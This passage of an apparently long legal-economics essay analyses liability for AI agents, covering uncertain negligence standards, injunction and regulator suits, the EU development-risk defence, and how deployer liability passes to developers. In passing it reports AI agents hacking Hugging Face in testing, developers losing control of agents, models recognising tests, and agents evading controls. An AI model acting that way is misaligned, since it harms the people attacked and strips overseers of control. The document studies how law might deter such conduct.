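Supporters of liability can reply that firms act on what they expect to pay, so liability can influence them before any verdict. Judges usually apply a new common-law rule to the case before them, so a firm cannot assume it is exempt from liability for harm it causes before the first ruling.

Firms have changed course before courts reached a judgment. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine family sued. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025, before its case settled. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Three days later it said it was cancelling the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, on the same day that Florida, which had sued in June, asked a court to restrict OpenAI's research. But *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from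 advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes the cancellation to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. Bad publicity and worried regulators could also explain much of the firms' behavior.

None of these steps replaced an agent with a tool. On October 1, within a week of announcing the pause, OpenAI began rolling out Dots, its system of autonomous agents. The pressure seems to have affected safeguards and timing more than the kind of product OpenAI wants to sell.

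Expectations also depend on what firms are uncertain about. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Craswell and Calfee explain why an unclear negligence standard can cause either too much care or too little. Let F(x) be the chance that a court finds a firm careless when it spends x on care. The firm minimizes x + F(x)p(x)H, so it keeps spending until

1 = −F(x)p′(x)H − F′(x)p(x)H.

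The best level of spending on care for society satisfies 1 = −p′(x)H. A firm that is uncertain about the standard has less reason to prevent accidents, because it might escape blame (F(x) is below one). But it also has an extra reason to spend on care, because each dollar makes a court less likely to blame it (the last term). If a little more spending makes blame much less likely, the firm will spend more than is efficient. If the standard is so uncertain that a little more spending hardly changes the chance of blame, the firm will spend too little.

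The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a firm's yearly risk of doing $1,000 billion in harm is 0.01e^(−x) and the efficient level of care is $2.3 billion. The calculations assume that the firm could pay in full and that it considers every standard within the stated range equally likely.

| What the firm expects from courts | Spending on care | Remaining yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
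| A known standard of $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion | 0.10% |
| A standard between $2.0 billion and $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion | 0.07% |
| A standard between $0.3 billion and $4.3 billion | $2.1 billion | 0.12% |
| A standard between $2.0 billion and $2.6 billion, but only a 40% chance that courts allow such claims at all | $1.4 billion | 0.25% |

The last row is closest to the present situation with agents. When the doubt is about whether the law covers the harm at all, a firm can't improve its chances by being careful, so the doubt only weakens the incentive. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Weil's warning that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

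Under graded liability, a little doubt about the line between agents and tools could be useful. The click-through agent in the earlier example earns $5 billion a year more than the agent with checkpoints and is expected to cause $40 billion in harm. If the checkpoints were certain to keep a product out of the strict tier, the firm would choose them if it saw at least a 12.5% chance that a court would put the click-through agent in that tier. If judgment came seven years after the harm and the firm used a 10% discount rate, the chance would have to be about 24%. Doubt has this effect only if firms are confident that courts will enforce the strict tier against somebody.

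An AI developer could be sued for going too fast, but also for agreeing with competitors to slow down. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

### Rules written in advance

A legislature can settle some of these questions before any harm occurs. California's law barring defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy took effect in January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face attack, and LASST's complaint relies on it. OpenAI can still dispute other parts of the case, but LASST should not have to spend years proving that a company can be liable for what its agents do by themselves.

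Two federal proposals would reduce uncertainty by different amounts. Stanciuc describes a bill by Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The bill would establish that victims have a claim, but courts would still have to decide what limits are reasonable, one model at a time. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, so courts would not have to decide what was reasonable.

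Most of Aguirre's safe harbors go further, because a firm with an approved safety case would know which liability rule applied to its product before anyone was hurt. The first firms to apply might still have to litigate what words such as "passive" mean, and a statute would not shorten trials about causation. The statute would mostly address uncertainty about the rule, and prejudgment interest would have to offset firms' discounting of delayed damages.

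### Injunctions

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before trial, sometimes within weeks, after considering how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Its effect does not depend on how heavily a firm discounts future damages or whether the firm could pay them. It is also the only remedy a court can offer against a disaster that would leave no one to sue.

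On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Their complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and also argues that the companies are creating a public nuisance. As evidence of danger, it cites executives' own warnings, including Amodei's.

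As Bot Mutiny explains, the complaint lists five practices: building AI that improves itself, developing AGI or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The last two are close to what graded liability targets. An order limited to those two would let a firm sell tools, while a freeze on all new models would also stop work on better tools.

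The suit faces serious obstacles. No statute forbids building AGI, so the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that it is unlawful or unfair under more general rules. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California courts normally require a private party that wins a preliminary injunction to post a bond in case the order was wrong. A bond covering a freeze on five of the largest AI developers could be far more than a nonprofit can afford. The defendants had not responded by November 13, and no ruling had been reported.

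In a narrower request, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The motion was still pending more than six weeks later. OpenAI has also been fighting to keep the case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Disputes over which court should hear a case can alone take months.

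Even if courts granted injunctions more readily, firms would have little reason to switch to tools before receiving one. In the running example, the firm could earn $30 billion a year from the agent until a judge stopped it, then sell the tool for $12 billion. Apart from wasted development costs, it would be no worse off than if it had built the tool from the start. An injunction therefore mainly affects the firm that receives it, whereas the prospect of damages also deters firms that never end up in court.

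### Regulators

A regulator can start investigating before any victim sues. California announced a formal investigation in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It served the subpoena in late September and sued in mid-November. A private plaintiff usually cannot demand a company's internal documents until after filing a suit, so an investigation can save a lot of time if the company cooperates. California says OpenAI did not cooperate. Stanciuc reports the state's complaint that the company sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents, and Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes the accusation as one of stonewalling.

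California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be about $200,000. If the court counted each of a million users whom OpenAI had misled, it would be $2.5 billion. The state also seeks disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the unlawful conduct. In principle, this could take away the $18 billion a year that makes the agent attractive, without anyone having to put a value on the harm. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were test versions, so it would be hard to say which profits came from them.

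The state still has to win in court. A regulator that cannot order a system stopped on its own authority can bring a case sooner than most victims could, but it must then wait for the same courts to rule.

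## Defenses for risks that could not have been known

By the time a court hears a case about an AI agent, researchers will probably know much more about how such agents fail than anyone knew when the developer released it. Many legal systems let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product was released. European lawyers call this the development-risk defense, while American lawyers usually discuss it as a question of foreseeability and the state of the art.

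Such a defense lowers expected liability by reducing q, the chance that the victims' claim succeeds. In the running example, a defense with a 64% chance of success would cut the agent's expected liability from $50 billion a year to $18 billion, which equals the agent's extra profit. If the defense were any more likely to succeed, the firm would build the agent.

### American law

Negligence requires a firm to guard only against risks it could reasonably have foreseen. American product liability often works the same way, despite its reputation for strictness. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks.

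Some courts have tried a harsher rule. In 1982 New Jersey's supreme court held that asbestos companies could be liable for failing to warn of a danger even if nobody could have known about it. Two years later, in a case about an antibiotic that discolored children's teeth, the court largely confined that ruling to asbestos. In 1998, in a case about breast implants, the highest court in Massachusetts gave up a similar rule. It now expects a manufacturer to know what an expert in the field would know and to find what reasonable testing would reveal.

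This issue arises even under the strict liability that Aguirre wants to borrow. The institute's current definition of an abnormally dangerous activity requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk. The maker of a new kind of agent could argue that nobody had foreseen the way it failed. Aguirre's legislation would largely remove that argument by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous in advance.

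### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It sets requirements for member states' own product liability laws and counts software as a product, so an AI developer is a manufacturer. A company that sells another developer's agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains.

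Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a developer to hand over evidence and must presume a defect if the developer does not comply. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

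Article 11 contains the development-risk defense, which requires the manufacturer to prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024), traces the word "objective" to a 1997 ruling by the European Court of Justice. Under that ruling, a court considers the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. Izquierdo Grau adds that machine translation has made it harder to plead ignorance of obscure foreign research.

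Under Article 11 of the directive, the defense also depends on what people learn after the release, while the manufacturer still controls the product. A manufacturer that can supply updates still has control. Suppose a developer releases an agent in January, researchers describe a fault in June, and the fault causes harm in December. If the developer runs the agent on its own servers, it should not be able to argue that the fault was unknown in January. Open-weight models are a harder case, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

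Under Article 11, manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. The directive withdraws that defense if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. It does not withdraw the development-risk defense in those cases, so a developer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the fault in its update.

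The presumptions raise q, and the development-risk defense lowers it. If the presumptions raised the victims' chance of proving a defect and its effects from 50% to 80%, but the defense then succeeded 30% of the time, q would be 56%, slightly higher than the 50% with neither rule.

### When it starts and where the defense survives

The directive covers products that companies first sell or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text said after December 9, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), but a correction in May moved the date. The EU has delayed a core part of its AI Act but not this directive. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 law, though AI developers release new models so often that this exception should soon matter little.

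Germany published its new law on October 27, but according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4. A victim generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a late national law could delay the new rights.

Europe has argued about the development-risk defense for half a century. Izquierdo Grau links it to thalidomide, a drug that a German company sold from 1957 without clinical trials and that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies there. A 1976 draft of the first European product liability law made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. The European Parliament then proposed exempting such defects. The 1985 compromise kept the exemption but let countries opt out.

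Article 18 of the new directive preserves that choice. A country can keep an existing exception if it notifies the European Commission by December 9, 2026. Fondazione Rosselli's *Study on the economic impact of development risk clause*, an older report for the Commission, lists the exceptions under the 1985 law. Reed Smith and Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, have reported on the new national laws and drafts.

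| Country | Departure from the defense |
|---|---|
| Finland | No defense for any product, under the old law or the new bill |
| Luxembourg | No defense for any product under the old law; no known progress on a new one by August 2026 |
| Germany | No defense for products of genetic engineering; separate rules for certain medicines |
| Hungary | Limits the defense for medicines used as instructed |
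| France | No defense for products derived from the human body under the old law |
| Spain | No defense for medicines and food under the old law |

The French exception may change. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), France's highest civil court has asked the Constitutional Council about the different treatment of people injured by different health products. In June, Inside Privacy listed nine countries that were keeping the defense, some with exceptions for particular industries. None of the exceptions in the table is specific to AI, although Finland's covers AI along with everything else.

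Finland is too small to influence what an AI company builds. If the $5 trillion harm in the example fell evenly on the world's population, people in Finland would suffer about $3.4 billion of it. At a 1% yearly risk, even if the company were certain to pay for that share, the agent's expected liability would rise by only $34 million a year.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive compensates individuals, but not companies, for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and damage to data that isn't used professionally at all. It does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned customers in October that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their banking credentials.

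The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have been a poor fit because the direct victim was a company. The models were also test versions, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither sold the product in the EU nor put it into service there.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with such cases. The Commission proposed it in 2022 so that victims, including companies, could more easily sue over harm caused by someone's fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants one that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the center-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

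### Paying for ignorance

A defense based on ignorance can make it profitable to stay ignorant. Suppose the agent's 1% risk comes from a one-in-five chance that its design contains a hidden fault, which would make the $5 trillion disaster 5% likely each year. Without the fault, the agent is harmless. A $1 billion study would show whether the fault exists.

If the firm does the study, there is an 80% chance it can sell a harmless agent for $30 billion and a 20% chance it must sell the $12 billion tool instead. After paying for the study, it can expect $25.4 billion in the first year. The table compares this with what the firm would earn without the study if it could pay all damages.

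| | No study | Study first |
|---|---|---|
| No development-risk defense | $12 billion, from the tool | $25.4 billion |
| Defense always succeeds for a fault nobody has found | $30 billion, from the agent | $25.4 billion |

Without the defense, the study is worth $13.4 billion to the firm. With it, doing the study costs the firm $4.6 billion, so it sells the agent without checking.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) shows that strict liability gives injurers the right incentive to investigate, because a firm that pays for all the harm gains as much as society does from finding and preventing it. This assumes that the firm can pay. Even with no defense, a firm with $400 billion to lose would expect to earn $26 billion from the agent without a study, and it would skip the study to save $0.6 billion.

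The European test is better than the simple defense in the table. If an ordinary study would have found the fault, it was discoverable, and the defense should fail. A firm able to pay damages in full would skip the study only if it saw at least a 91% chance of persuading the court that the fault could not have been discovered, and the firm would bear the burden of proof.

The test is weaker when finding the fault would require a method that does not exist yet. A developer may lose the defense by neglecting a standard check, but not by failing to try to invent a better one. Much of the safety research on advanced AI is an attempt to invent such methods, and outsiders often cannot do this research without access to the models. The companies that benefit from the defense therefore have a lot of influence over how long such faults remain undiscoverable.

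### Paying for the unknowable

Companies have a reasonable complaint about losing the defense, because making them pay for a fault that no study could have found cannot improve their studies or their safeguards. Insurers may also refuse to cover a danger they cannot describe. Izquierdo Grau notes that most respondents to the Commission's consultation opposed abolishing the defense.

But a firm can know that its product might fail without knowing how. A developer can see that agents are new, powerful and poorly understood, and can expect some to cause harm in ways it did not foresee. If it has to pay for that harm, it has a reason to sell fewer agents or none. The payments would also compensate victims, who would otherwise bear the losses from a risk they did not choose.

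An executive who has never considered a type of disaster gives it no weight (w is zero), so abolishing the defense has no effect on the executive's plans. It would have more effect on a cautious company that sets money aside for unknown dangers, but such a company needs the pressure least.

Omri Ben-Shahar, a legal scholar, asked in a 1998 article whether courts should judge products by hindsight. Under a hindsight test, a court would ask whether selling the product would have been reasonable had the manufacturer known what experts know by the time of the trial. The agent in the example would fail, because its expected harm of $50 billion a year exceeds the $18 billion of extra profit. A court might also count the benefits to customers, which could change the answer. An agent that did some unforeseen harm but was clearly worth having would pass, and its maker would owe nothing.

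Judging manufacturers in hindsight removes the reward for not looking for risks before a release, but it can discourage research afterward, because a discovery could increase the manufacturer's liability for every copy already in use. The discovery would also help the manufacturer repair those copies, so the effect on research would depend on how easily it could update them. People also tend to overestimate how predictable a disaster was once it has happened, so a jury might treat a 1% risk as though it had been 20%.

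### New products and familiar ones

The defense protects new products better than familiar ones. Two hypothetical agents each earn $30 billion and carry a 1% yearly risk. Customers have used the first for five years, and researchers have documented its failures, so the defense has only a 10% chance of succeeding. The second is based on a new design, so the defense has a 70% chance. Expected liability is $45 billion for the familiar agent and $15 billion for the new one.

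A firm that could pay damages in full would withdraw the familiar agent and sell the new one, because that would leave it $15 billion, compared with $12 billion from the tool. A development-risk defense in the top tier could therefore favor the most advanced systems, the opposite of what graded liability is meant to do.

Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argue almost the opposite in *Torts and Innovation* (2008), concluding that tort law in effect taxes innovators and subsidizes those who copy conventional technology. Where courts judge care and design by custom, an innovator has no custom to cite.

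Both effects can appear in one lawsuit, because custom mostly concerns precautions while the development-risk defense concerns knowledge. A novel agent may seem reckless compared with the usual practice of having a person approve each payment, even if nobody could have predicted how it would fail. Parchomovsky and Stein regard this penalty on novelty as a defect in the law. Aguirre might welcome the penalty if it led a company to keep the person in charge, but it would also apply to a developer that tried an unfamiliar safeguard.

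The penalty probably fades quickly in AI. The leading developers release similar products within months of one another, and a trial takes place years later. By then, it may be customary to let agents act without approval. The developer could then argue that its precautions matched its competitors' and that the science of the time could not have revealed the risk.

### Can AI developers plead ignorance?

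AI developers have already described many of the dangers themselves. California says OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of agents in testing, and Anthropic has warned its investors about harmful autonomous actions. Either company would find it hard to argue in court that nobody knew agents might break into computers.

An English case suggests how a court might treat a danger that developers know about but cannot detect in a particular instance. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The authorities knew that some donated blood was infected but had no test to show which bags. The High Court, applying the British version of the 1985 law, rejected the development-risk defense because the risk itself was known. A developer that knows its agents occasionally ignore instructions, but cannot predict when, is in a similar position.

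The developer would try to define the defect more narrowly. It could say that everyone knew agents sometimes misbehaved, but that nobody could have found the particular flaw that made this model attack a power grid. This argument would be difficult to make in American courts, which usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. It might work better for an unprecedented disaster, such as one in which thousands of agents from different companies interacted in a way no researcher had considered.

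Passing safety tests may not help the developer much either. The developer could argue that nobody could have discovered the fault, because its model behaved perfectly in every available test. But the victims could reply that it released the agent despite the warning by Bengio and colleagues that models increasingly recognize tests.

Past experience also suggests that courts will not often accept the defense. Fondazione Rosselli found that its use in Europe was "still rather limited". But that finding predates modern AI, and the failures of most older products were better understood, so a low success rate for kettles and cars is weak evidence of how courts would treat a rare disaster caused by an agent.

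### The price of publishing

If developers can avoid liability by showing that a risk could not have been known, publishing a safety report can increase their expected liability. Suppose a developer reports that its agents sometimes evade their controls, and this reduces the defense's chance of success from 70% to 20%. In the running example, the developer's expected liability would rise from $15 billion to $40 billion a year. Competitors with similar agents might also prefer that the report not be published, since it would add to the knowledge accessible to everyone and could weaken their defense too.

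Hiding the report is risky under the European rules. A company that has found a fault cannot honestly claim that nobody could have found it, and a court can order it to produce the evidence. So a company worried only about liability is safest if it avoids the research, or doesn't write down what it finds, as some lawyers advised after the cyberattacks that Schwarcz and Wolff studied.

AI companies publish unflattering results anyway, perhaps to satisfy regulators, to warn customers, or because their researchers consider it important. Doing so has also cost them little in court so far. But plaintiffs have started to quote their admissions and warnings. If such cases produce large awards, the companies' lawyers will have a stronger argument for disclosing less.

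A legislature could require safety reports and limit their use in court. American evidence rules already prevent plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, partly so that manufacturers are not afraid to make repairs. A similar rule for safety reports would protect disclosure but make some valid claims harder to prove.

Removing the defense would deal with the problem more directly, because a report could no longer make a company lose it. Plaintiffs could still use the report to prove what caused the harm or to seek punitive damages.

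### A top tier without the defense

To keep the defense out of Aguirre's strict tier, the statute would have to state explicitly that liability applies whether or not anyone could have discovered the danger. Otherwise courts might read a foreseeability requirement into it. The table shows the agent's yearly expected liability and the firm's choice with and without a defense that succeeds 70% of the time.

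| Firm | With the defense | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full and weighs the risk correctly | $15 billion, agent | $50 billion, tool |
| Can pay in full but gives the risk half its weight | $7.5 billion, agent | $25 billion, tool |
| Can pay in full after seven years, discounting at 10% a year | $7.7 billion, agent | $25.7 billion, tool |
| Owners can lose only $1.5 trillion | $4.5 billion, agent | $15 billion, agent |

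Removing the defense changes the choice in the first three rows. In the last row, the owners still have too little to lose.

Keeping the defense for tools but not for full agents would preserve the grading. A developer of a limited system would pay only for defects that someone could have found, while a developer of a full agent would also pay for those that no one could have found. A company that doubted how well it understood its product would then have a reason to build the limited system.

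European countries could try this without a new directive. Article 18 lets a member state remove the defense for a specific category of products if the measure serves the public interest and is proportionate. A country could choose general-purpose agents that act without human approval. It would have to notify the Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion. The directive forbids making the rest of the country's product liability law stricter, and victims would still have to show that the agent was defective.

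The effect would be modest even if all 27 EU countries did it. The EU has about 450 million people, so if the harm in the example fell evenly on the world's population, its residents would suffer around $270 billion of it. If the firm were certain to pay for all of that harm, its expected cost would be $2.7 billion a year, or about 15% of what it gains by choosing the agent.

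## Whether liability on deployers reaches developers

Someone harmed by an AI agent will often sue the business that was using it, because that is the company they dealt with. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline was the only defendant. If cases about agents go the same way, the developer's share of the damages (s in the formula for expected liability) could be close to zero.

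The developer may still lose money if customers who are held liable can recover the damages from it. Aguirre's strict tier makes developers and hosts directly liable, so it doesn't depend on this recovery. But ordinary fault-based law covers everything outside that tier, and all agents until a legislature adopts the tier. Under that law, a business that used an agent carefully owes no damages, so it has none to recover from the developer.

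### How the cost can travel

The simplest way for liability on deployers to reach developers is through the agent's price. Suppose 100 businesses value an agent at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100 a day, and running it costs the developer nothing. The developer earns most by charging $50 a day. The table shows what happens if each customer's agent also causes an expected $20 of harm a day, which someone has to pay for.

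| | Price | Price plus any damages the customer pays | Customers | Developer's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $50 | $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| Developer pays the damages | $60 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 |
| Customers pay the damages | $40 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 |

The developer loses 36% of its profit in both cases. Customers who have to pay damages treat the damages as part of the price, so the developer must charge less to keep those customers. The calculation adapts a model by Galasso and Luo, who note that it makes no difference which company is liable as long as none can go bankrupt and nothing else gets in the way of bargaining.

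Customers can also recover money directly from a developer through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to cover copyright claims against many of their business customers. Those promises move costs to the developer, but copyright claims cost about the same for a tool as for an agent. A promise to cover damage by agents would add to the liability gap between agents and tools.

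Without an indemnity, a customer that has paid more than its share of the damages can sue the developer for contribution. If an agent's break-in causes $5 million in harm and a court finds the developer 60% responsible, a customer that paid the whole award could try to recover $3 million from the developer.

### What stops it

Contracts often limit that recovery. Software companies commonly cap what they owe a business customer at the fees it paid over the previous year. A customer that had paid $200,000 might therefore recover only that much of the $3 million. Congress could restrict such caps. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, includes a title on "unconscionable" limits on liability, meaning limits too unfair for a court to enforce.

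Caps don't stop customers from paying less for a risky product, but customers have to know it is risky. Suppose an agent's everyday mistakes cost its customers $500 million a year, and a $100 million improvement would halve that. The developer could charge customers up to $250 million more in total if they could see the improvement, but would otherwise have no reason to pay for it. Customers can easily see whether a product is an agent or a tool, so prices may give developers a stronger reason to choose tools than to make agents safer. But even the full $500 million is far less than the agent's extra profit of $18 billion.

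A developer with few rivals can refuse indemnities and even require customers to cover its legal costs. A large bank may be able to negotiate, but a dental practice has to accept the standard terms. Market power gives less protection against falling demand, since the developer in the table has no rivals and still loses 36% of its profit.

### One provider and several competitors

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the bargaining between a company that supplies a language model and several competing businesses that buy it, such as travel agencies that use it to answer questions. The language model lowers the businesses' costs, but it sometimes gives bad advice, which leads to fines or damages their reputation.

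The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each business over a fee. Each business can add safety training of its own before they all compete for customers. A business's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b ÷ nᵝ,

where n is the effective amount of safety training, b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, β is how quickly training reduces them, and a is every other cost.

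The businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximize the whole industry's profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. The provider may spend too little, because it benefits from safety only through its fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what a safer model is worth to each business. The businesses would gain as a group by paying for more safety training, but each one negotiates separately.

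The shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider gets half the gain from each bargain and must quadruple its training to make it twice as useful to customers. Tsoy's formulas then imply that a provider charging a subscription does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. If it charges by the token, which discourages use, the figure falls to about 18% with five moderately similar competitors. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage charges.

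In this calculation, the businesses make up for the missing training, so the provider's neglect wastes money without causing more accidents. A small company that rents an agent may not be able to do the same. Tsoy also finds that a provider with more bargaining power invests at least as much in safety, and often more, because it keeps more of the gain. So the market power that lets a developer refuse indemnities can also give it a reason to make its product safer.

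Tsoy then considers a law that moves some of the businesses' existing liability to the provider. The provider raises its fees to cover the liability, and nobody's profit or spending on safety changes.

If the law adds new liability instead, preventing accidents becomes more valuable, but AI becomes less profitable, which leaves less to gain from improving it. For example, if the new liability raised the cost of preventable accidents by 50% and reduced sales by 4%, the incentive to invest in safety would rise by 44%. If it raised that cost by only 2%, with the same drop in sales, the incentive would fall by about 2%. The second case arises when most of the new liability is for accidents that training cannot prevent. Tsoy treats the loss of profitability as a drawback, but Aguirre is counting on it to make companies give up the most dangerous systems.

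The model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers frequent, modest errors that decline predictably with more training, and it assumes the businesses can pay for them. Its finding that moving liability to the provider only raises fees is therefore weak evidence about a disaster that would bankrupt the customer.

### Customers who cannot pay

Suppose the agent in the running example has 10,000 business customers, and the $5 trillion disaster would come from one customer's copy. Each customer then has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it in a given year. A business with $50 million to lose would count that risk as a $50 annual cost, which would hardly affect what it would pay for the agent. The table shows the total expected liability under different rules.

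| Who is liable | Most that victims could collect | Expected liability per year |
|---|---|---|
| The customer, a business with $50 million | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| The customer, a bank with $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| The business first, then a developer with $400 billion | about $400 billion | $4 billion |
| The bank first, then the same developer | $500 billion | $5 billion |

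When the customer is a small business, making the developer liable too makes the agent's expected liability about 8,000 times as large. But every figure in the table is well below $18 billion, so the developer would still build the agent.

In 2005, the economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier asked who should pay when customers harm strangers with a product and cannot afford the damages. As Galasso and Luo summarize their results, it can be best for the manufacturer to pay whatever the customer cannot. But it may be better to hold only customers liable if they differ from one another or know things about themselves that the manufacturer does not.

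For example, suppose 9,000 customers supervise their agents closely and each do an expected $100,000 of harm a year, while 1,000 careless customers each do $5 million. None of them can pay damages. A developer that had to pay for all the harm, but could not tell careful customers from careless ones, would need to charge every customer about $590,000 more. Careful customers would then pay far more than the harm they cause, and careless ones far less. Some careful customers would leave, which would raise the average harm and push the price up further.

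AI developers may be able to avoid some of this. When an agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see much of what the agent does, and can charge careless customers more or cut them off. The developer has much less control over customers who download an open-weight model.

### When DuPont stopped supplying implant makers

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Each contained about five cents' worth of a DuPont polymer. Several years after the joints went on sale, surgeons noticed that many were breaking apart and that patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and its patients sought compensation from DuPont.

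According to Galasso and Luo, 1,605 patients and spouses took part in 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million. The company had earned only a few thousand dollars from selling the material for these joints. During the same period, silicone suppliers faced many lawsuits over breast implants.

DuPont had warned implant makers that it did not make its materials for medical use and that they had to judge the safety of their products themselves. After the lawsuits, it refused to sell materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded that buyers indemnify them and prove they had enough insurance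 and other assets to do so.

Galasso and Luo used patents to measure the effect on research. They sorted American medical device patents filed from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow technical categories, then compared the categories made up mostly of implants with the rest. They excluded jaw and breast implants so that the failure of those products would not drive the result.

Before 1990, the gap between the two groups was fairly stable. If it had stayed the same, the average implant category would have had 1.54 patents a year from 1990 on. It actually had 36% fewer, a shortfall of 0.56 patents a year. The shortfall began in 1990 and grew as more suppliers left the market. Applications to sell new implants in the government's highest-risk class also fell, by about half in one comparison.

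The loss of suppliers was probably an important cause of the fall in implant patenting, though it may not have been the only one. Patients might have become afraid of implants, or implant makers might have feared being sued themselves. To separate these explanations from the loss of suppliers, Galasso and Luo compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which faced similar demand and similar legal risks when they sold in the United States but could more easily buy materials from suppliers elsewhere. Patenting by American makers fell considerably more. Hospital records also showed no significant drop in implant procedures compared with other procedures.

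Galasso and Luo found no significant effect on patents for the polymers themselves. Even DuPont's patenting of the affected materials did not decline compared with its patenting of other chemicals. Implants made up so little of the suppliers' revenue that losing those sales gave them no reason to change their research.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability for implants if their materials were not defective and they took no part in designing, testing or producing the implants. Four or five years later, implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. The exemption may have caused the recovery, but implant makers had also been looking for other suppliers and offering them stronger indemnities. Patenting did not rise above its old level to make up for the lost years, which suggests that companies had abandoned inventions during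 those years instead of postponing them.

Suppliers left the market even though DuPont won at trial. So liability can affect a company well up the supply chain, even one that expects to win in court, if its legal costs are much larger than its profit from the customers involved.

But this changed what suppliers sold without changing their research. An AI developer could respond the same way. Suppose hospitals bring in 2% of the agent's $30 billion profit, or $600 million a year, and create $2 billion of expected liability. The developer would stop selling to hospitals, keep the other $29.4 billion, and continue its research on agents. Startups that built medical products on its models would lose much more.

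The DuPont comparison is weaker for agents as a whole, because an AI developer may earn much of its revenue from them. Giving up agents would be a far bigger decision than abandoning implants was for DuPont, and would be more likely to affect research.

The suppliers that withdrew also did little to distinguish safe implants from dangerous ones. Patenting fell among companies of every size and for inventions of both high and low value. Galasso and Luo estimate the lost benefits at $4.1 billion a year or more, without fully counting the injuries avoided. A raw material supplier often cannot judge the products that other companies make from its material, so it may refuse to supply a whole industry. If an AI developer stopped serving hospitals, they would lose its tools as well as its agents, which would work against graded liability's aim of moving customers from agents to tools.

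### Two proposals in Congress

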